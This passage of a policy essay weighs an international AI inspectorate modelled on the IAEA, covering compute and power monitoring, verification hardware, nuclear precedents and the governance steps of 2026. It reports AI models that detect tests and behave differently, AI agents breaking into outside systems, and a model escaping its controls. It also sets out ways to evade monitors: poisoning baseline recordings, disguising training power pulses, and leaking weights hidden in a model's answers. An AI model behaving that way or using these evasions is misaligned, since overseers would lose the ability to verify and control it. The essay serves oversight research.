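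This method has a serious weakness in the baseline recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely. It also raised no false alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the baseline recording closely. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with a state's first declaration.

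Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson trained only a very small model. Installing one meter for the whole site would be far simpler than fitting probes to all 29,000 chips in the example. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this approach in a simulation. Thousands of chips training together compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. That rate drifts, but software can track it. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

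An operator could disguise the pulse by varying the amount of work in each step. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. Small experiments suggested that the disguise would roughly double or triple the compute needed, or increase it even more. An operator might accept that, but would need more chips and power, which other inspectors might notice. According to the simulation study, other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

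Power readings can suggest that a model is being trained, but they can't show which model or what data the developer used. For that, inspectors need records that the operator can't secretly alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable in and out of a data centre. The devices would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the original data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later ask to check the data behind a random sample.

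Inspectors can keep this work manageable by checking a random sample of records. If an operator falsifies a share *p* of its records and inspectors check *k* of them, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. The device exists only as a design, though its inventors think a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

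Inspectors would also have to confirm that the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs. AI chips do many approximate sums in parallel, so the same question can produce slightly different results, and a cheat could hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software gives identical results, down to the last bit, as long as the inspector knows certain settings. With a mathematical proof, inspectors would not need to re-run the model, but the proof can take hundreds of seconds for one answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut this to milliseconds by checking a random sample of the calculation, but this gives weaker guarantees. These methods apply to running a model, but repeating part of a huge training run is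 harder.

A meter inside each chip would be the most direct check on a compute threshold. The H100 already counts its operations, but the operator's software can access the counters. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, the training run in the example would need only about 70 chips by the earliest of those dates. Until then, thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP depend on what developers report.

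Inspectors could confirm without new technology that a data centre is switched off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats shutdown as a last resort for governments that don't trust the monitoring. It would be reliable, but it would end all the useful work the chips were doing.

### Can inspectors check without stealing secrets?

A developer's model and methods may be worth billions, and some AI chips are used for military work. Sending inspectors would be an obvious way for a rival country to steal these secrets.

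A power probe that can reveal forbidden training might also reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical measurements to recover the design of AI models and even their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A slow meter at the edge of the site should give away much less.

The network device deals with secrecy more directly. Inspectors would receive only hashes, and the underlying data would go to a secure facility that reports whether the data breaks the rules. Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving. But someone would have to build and guard the secure facility, and both sides would have to trust it.

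Code is harder to protect because it is often the secret itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and tell inspectors only about violations. Inspectors would then have to trust the AI reviewer not to miss anything or be tricked, even though AI is the technology they are there to control.

### What a count of chips would miss

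Even a perfect register of large data centres would leave several ways round a limit on training.

A developer could spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. This is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data, but Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Inspectors could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones. The treaty drafted by Scher and others in 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find sites about 600 times that size, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants.

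Experiments are smaller still. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed using the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s, according to research that Scher cites. He regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips, but it could make progress for some time before then.

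A threshold for training compute also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. Recent models give better answers when they work for longer, so an operator can get more out of a permitted model by giving it more compute. And a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Barnett thinks this matters most for models that can do AI research, since they could improve the technology without a large training run.

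Unlike with plutonium, someone can take a copy of a model without removing the original, so nothing would be missing from a stock check. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also makes many copies across different chips. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". He concludes that preventing a dangerous model from being trained would be far easier than containing it afterwards.

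Researchers have made some progress in detecting the theft of model weights. A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to detect this by checking whether the answers are ones the model would normally give, using models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. The method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) can check after every answer while keeping false alarms rare. Within 250 answers, it failed to catch some thieves who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, so even an undetected thief would get very little of a large model. A password or a short piece of code could still get out, and neither method would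 detect someone physically taking a drive that holds the weights.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and inspectors can't recall one that thousands of people already have. Users can also remove its safety training. Gomes, an adviser to Brazil's Federal District government, cites an experiment in which this took ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing, far less than any proposed threshold. He argues against banning open models, saying that restrictions would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and that poorer countries rely on open models because they can't train their own. He would instead put safeguards into the chips and create an institution with some of the IAEA's functions. But older chips wouldn't have the safeguards, and smaller models already run on ordinary computers.

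### Who can judge a model?

The harder objection is that compute is an input, while governments care about what a model can do. This would remain a problem even if inspectors could count every operation. The figures published in Kaplan's reply to OpenAI show how much two models' capabilities can differ after similar pretraining. A threshold that was sensible in 2024 may also be far too high by 2027.

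Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues defend compute thresholds anyway in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They call compute an "indirect" proxy for risk, but they say officials can measure it before a model exists. Capability tests come later and find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. They propose using both. An expert panel would lower the compute threshold when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. This is sensible, but the panel would have to act quickly. At the rates in the table above, a threshold reviewed annually could be ten times too high by the next review.

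The panel would also need to understand the models. A nuclear inspector doesn't need to know how to design a bomb, because weighing and sampling plutonium is a separate skill. Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous may take much the same expertise as building it, and most people with that expertise work for the developers. Eric Schmidt argued for self-regulation on these grounds.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the problem gets worse as models improve. Oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees. If a company keeps a simple program secret, a court can order it to disclose the code, and an expert can work out what the program does. But recent AI models can detect a test and behave differently during it, and access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Plutonium, by contrast, weighs the same whether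 or not it is being inspected. Rost presents the wider pattern as a hypothesis based on one person's ratings of six cases, but models that behave differently during tests are a problem for any inspectorate.

Inspectors wouldn't need to match the developers' expertise to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, reported the results honestly, and released the same model it tested. Baker and colleagues include such checks in their plan. Financial auditors do similar work without being able to run the companies they audit. But somebody would still have to decide which tests matter and what result is too dangerous, a question Baker and colleagues leave to others.

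Because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, an inspectorate would probably depend heavily on people who work there. Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, and several of the most practical have been used elsewhere for decades. An AI agency could copy two of them without developing new sensors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

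Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but of uncertain value, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret frontier project would currently need many skilled staff, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to one. This makes it difficult to recruit a team without anyone noticing or talking. Keeping a project secret will become easier as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer employees would be able to report it.

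## Could such a body be founded, enforce its rules and act quickly?

Even with good instruments, an AI inspectorate would be of little use unless governments founded it in time and acted promptly on its findings. The only requirement Altman stated in New Delhi was that the body be able to respond rapidly, and he thought early superintelligence might be about two years away. The IAEA came into legal existence three years and seven months after the speech that proposed it. At that pace, an agency proposed on 19 February 2026 would come into being in October 2029.

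### The slow history of nuclear control

The first plan for nuclear control failed. In June 1946, ten months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an international authority that would control the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

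*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which discuss the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and they conclude that no country will think a proposal fair if it locks in a rival's lead. Their conclusion is relevant to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead several of the bodies it proposed after New Delhi.

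President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments would give some of their uranium to an agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and power generation. They would keep their own nuclear programmes, and their weapons if they had any. The Soviet Union was doubtful at first but helped to finish the agency's Statute in 1956. To reach agreement, the negotiators accepted a weak, largely voluntary inspectorate in the Statute, which took effect in 1957.

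| Step | Began with | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposal to the UN, June 1946 | Never | |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Compulsory safeguards under the NPT | UN resolution asking for a treaty, December 1961 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, 1991 | Board approved the model text, May 1997 | About 6 years |
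| Accident notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

The NPT took so long mainly because interests had to change first. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Drafting a treaty faster would do little to produce that understanding.

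The Additional Protocol was slow for a different reason. Few doubted after Iraq that inspectors needed wider access, but the Board could only approve a model text, which each state then had to adopt itself. More than 140 have done so, but the states that most need the stronger inspections also have the most reason to refuse them. Iran signed in 2003, applied the protocol voluntarily for about two years, and stopped in 2006 when the Board reported it to the Security Council.

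In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that earlier verification systems took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long." Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the line with approval. Anthropic's example was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles. The treaty took less time than Anthropic implied, since formal talks began in 1981 and inspectors were at work by the summer of 1988. But both sides had already spent decades building spy satellites and learning how to negotiate about weapons. The United States and China have no such history with AI, and Goldstein considers China unlikely to join.

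A crisis can make governments act sooner. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, because the atomic bomb had frightened them. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 may have created a similar opportunity, but so far governments have mostly used it to obtain voluntary promises.

### Chernobyl and the fast treaties

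Altman could have meant an emergency service or a way of changing rules quickly. Nuclear history is much more encouraging about the emergency service.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it publicly only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. The first, which took effect in October, requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident that could affect them. The second, which took effect the following February, sets out how a country can ask for help.

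Every country wanted to know about the next cloud of fallout, including the Soviet Union, whose neighbours had reactors of their own. The IAEA already existed, so the diplomats had somewhere to meet and experts to consult. The drafters worked from voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which the IAEA had published after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Above all, the conventions required very little of governments, which did not have to close reactors or admit inspectors. Governments did not agree on binding duties for the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, and even then they relied on countries reviewing one another's reports.

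An AI accident convention looks achievable for much the same reasons, and it would fit Altman's words better than an inspectorate would. The main difficulty is deciding what to report. The 1986 convention covers releases of radioactive material that cross a border and could matter to another country's safety, which are fairly easy to recognise. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Ortega, in a work that Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events count. In the United States, California's law on frontier models already requires reports on four categories of risk, and officials there have worked with New York on a common definition of an AI incident, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

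AI accidents are also easier to hide. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, and Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its systems before OpenAI connected them with its own tests. But if a model escapes its controls and stays inside the company's network, outsiders have nothing to detect. A convention would therefore depend on companies reporting their near misses to a government, and on that government telling rival governments.

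Even a prompt warning does not stop an emergency. The 1986 conventions give the IAEA no right to enter a damaged plant or issue orders, and a country may decline a request for help. A country with a reactor fire will usually try to put it out. But a copied AI model might be running on rented computers in several countries, and somebody would need authority to switch them off, probably within hours. Governments could agree beforehand that each will switch off the computers on its own territory.

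Aviation offers a better example than the IAEA of how to change rules quickly. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states object, and a state that does not comply has to declare how its practice differs. Because silence counts as consent, a standard can change without approval from 190 parliaments. An AI agency could use the same method to lower a compute threshold every few months.

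Requiring everyone's consent lets a single country block changes. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology. It decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists on its own. The aviation method avoids this problem, but it lets a country declare that it will not follow a rule it dislikes. The United States and China would surely insist on the same freedom in an AI body.

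### What happens when a state breaks the rules?

North Korea is the nuclear system's worst failure, although the inspectors did their job. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Within months, their analysis of samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

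A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions five days after the test and more than thirteen years after the Board's first report.

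According to Wasil and colleagues, an exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its commitments. UN sanctions followed in December 2006. The most successful period began with a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, but it had no power to hold the United States to the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped keeping its side.

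The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way round the veto in the UN Security Council. If a participating country complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China deny that they are valid. An AI treaty could copy the mechanism, but only if the countries with vetoes agreed to it in advance.

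That condition is the biggest weakness in an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. According to UN scientific panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Both countries have vetoes on the Security Council, so a body that referred violations there could get almost any country punished, but not the United States or China.

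Rules would be easier to enforce against companies than against a state like North Korea, which no court or regulator could compel to comply. American courts and regulators can make OpenAI obey the law, and Chinese officials have at least as much power over Chinese developers. If the two governments wanted to keep an agreement, they could enforce it at home with little help from the UN. That enforcement would be unreliable if a government backed a company that was cheating, or ran a secret project itself.

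The two countries could also inspect each other without an agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) did under the START treaties, which limited their nuclear weapons. Under the first treaty, inspectors from one country kept a permanent watch on certain missile plants in the other, and a joint commission dealt with complaints by consensus. Such an arrangement needs only two signatures, so it might be quicker to set up, but it is also easy to abandon. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, and the United States could do little more than respond in kind, for example by cancelling Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so.

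### Has the IAEA model failed?

Critics often cite such cases against an "IAEA for AI". Hatz finds the same objections throughout the literature: the IAEA struggles to enforce its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes too quickly, private companies do most AI development, and countries disagree about the risks. Many of the works conclude that a new body should not copy any one institution.

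The charge of weak enforcement is accurate, but the blame belongs partly to the Security Council, which was responsible for the thirteen-year delay over North Korea. The wider record is also better than the famous failures suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them in 2026. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and let IAEA inspectors confirm that it had done so.

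It is hard to know how much inspectors did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries had no use for a bomb or could rely on American protection. Ord, one of the writers in Hatz's review, points out that history has no control group, and Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point about learning from a single case. A record of few failures may also not be good enough for AI. The world has lived with a North Korean bomb for twenty years, but OpenAI argued for an agency because a single uncontrolled superintelligence might end humanity.

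The argument about consensus usually contrasts AI with Hiroshima, which makes the nuclear case sound easier than it was. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but countries still did not agree on who should control it, and the Baruch Plan failed less than a year and a half later. The NPT did not require its members to share one view of nuclear weapons, since five of them kept their arsenals.

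Countries still disagree about what AI policy is for. More than 1,500 governments, companies and other groups submitted their views before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Yet participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought views on the risks were converging, partly because the major scientific reviews now list similar ones. They also noticed the reviews' categories of risk in Chinese law. If they are right, the larger dispute is over what to do about the risks and who would have to give something up.

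Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and deterrence, and it shows what is likely to fail. An AI agency's designers can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan, for example. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to take seriously, because statesmen once debated handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority.

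Her argument is persuasive, but her selection of works favours it. She included only works that engage closely with nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and writers who think the comparison is a waste of time are less likely to have written a detailed historical study of it. Her argument also supports studying the IAEA more than founding another one. Altman used the comparison as a short description of the body he wanted, which is the one use where the similarities matter a great deal.

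### What would an AI version of the NPT offer?

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. This bargain is unequal by design. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. More than half a century later, all five such states still have their weapons, despite promising to negotiate on disarmament.

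India thought the NPT's terms discriminatory and stayed out. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India anyway. Other governments have surely noticed that India, which hosted Altman's speech, has obtained much of what the NPT promises without giving up the bomb.

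Belfield proposes an AI counterpart called the Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency certified that they properly regulated frontier training. The agreement would begin with a register giving each chip a unique identity. Exporters would then track who held the chips, auditors would check a random sample, and later chips would have built-in security features. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, members would likewise regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from non-members.

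Such an offer would attract many countries. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI. The offer would also solve part of the enforcement problem, because exporters could stop deliveries to a violator without asking the Security Council.

A treaty closely modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt the United States and China, the countries that most need inspecting. An AI treaty would have to put its strictest duties on them, but they have the least need for anything it could offer. American companies design the leading chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut those companies off from manufacturing, but both rely on American military support. China is trying hard to make its own chips, and each success would weaken the threat of losing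 imports.

The equivalent of the disarmament promise might be for the leaders to accept inspections and limits themselves. If they didn't, other countries could fairly complain that the agreement was meant to preserve the leaders' advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, make this criticism of schemes based on controlling chips.

Another problem, as the Indian test showed, is that help with peaceful uses can become help with dangerous ones. Those uses are even harder to separate for AI chips than for reactors, since the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a forbidden model. Sharing finished models over the internet would be safer than sharing chips, because the supplier could watch for misuse. But it would also leave the customer dependent on the supplier, a risk shown by Washington's cut-off of Anthropic's models in June.

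### What governments had set up by December 2026

Governments and the UN took many steps on AI between June and December 2026. Several of them reproduce a piece of the IAEA.

| Arrangement | Nearest IAEA function | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with companies | Outside checks on developers | Voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor |
| US–China incident channel | Warning other countries of an accident | Neither side has said what counts as an incident |
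| World AI Cooperation Organization | Help with peaceful uses | No Western members |
| UN scientific panel | Expert assessment | Makes no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | Annual meeting of all members | Cannot negotiate or bind anyone |
| Paris Call | Testing and incident alerts | No deadlines, and neither the US nor China has signed |

None of these arrangements gives international inspectors the right to enter a developer's premises. They also have no board that can vote on whether a country has broken its commitments, and no other body to refer violations to.

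The European Union comes closest to having such powers, within its own market. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The EU has leverage because American companies do not want to lose its 450 million customers. A company could still avoid these powers by training a dangerous model abroad and never selling it in Europe.

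In the United States, President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments from developers to legislation. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not specify what officials should do with that time, beyond working out which models it covers.

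On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws, which leaves room for something stricter. Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

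The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible response to the year's break-ins. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and an auditor whom the company hires and can replace is in a much weaker position than an IAEA inspector.

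Trump has shown no wish to extend even this much abroad. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but finds it unclear which incidents would justify a call or what either side would have to say. The White House announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua, China's state news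 agency, still wrote "artificial intelligence" in its own announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

This channel is the closest thing to the rapid response Altman asked for, and it took the two governments only months. But it is narrower than the 1986 convention, since it covers two countries and has no published duty to report. Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, immediately set a limit on it, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

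Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries develop AI, so it resembles the promotional half of the IAEA. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that few African countries had joined. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India joined in February. It had grown to 24 signatories by the end of June, many of them seeking assurances that they would keep access to American models. Either group could attach safety conditions to what it offers, as nuclear suppliers did in the 1950s, but neither has announced any.

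The UN has the widest membership but the least power. All 193 member states could attend the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, where the UN's scientific panel presented its first report. The panel's chairs made no recommendations because they feared turning the evidence into a political dispute. The Dialogue cannot draft treaties, and Camelli and de Mooij point out that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. They still hope it will lead to a negotiated "roadmap", with a common framework for testing frontier models and a paper on what kind of permanent body to create. The options they list are a council, a mechanism linking existing agencies, and an observatory, but not an inspectorate. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027 and so far has no mandate to meet after that.

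Smaller groups of countries have not gone much further. The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alert system would cover more countries than the US–China channel, but not the US or China, where an incident is most likely to begin.

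Guterres asked for considerably more at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. He urged governments to create a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing system and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments "acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

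Guterres's request is more definite than Altman's because it sets a deadline and demands independent checks. He did not say whether the overseers could enter a laboratory or what would happen to a country that refused them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports his appeal alongside the White House accord, which leaves the companies largely to regulate themselves. The industry is also divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. A year would be far less time than it took to found the IAEA. It would be about twice as long as governments needed after Chernobyl, but they were asking much less of one another then. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have less than eleven months to meet the deadline.
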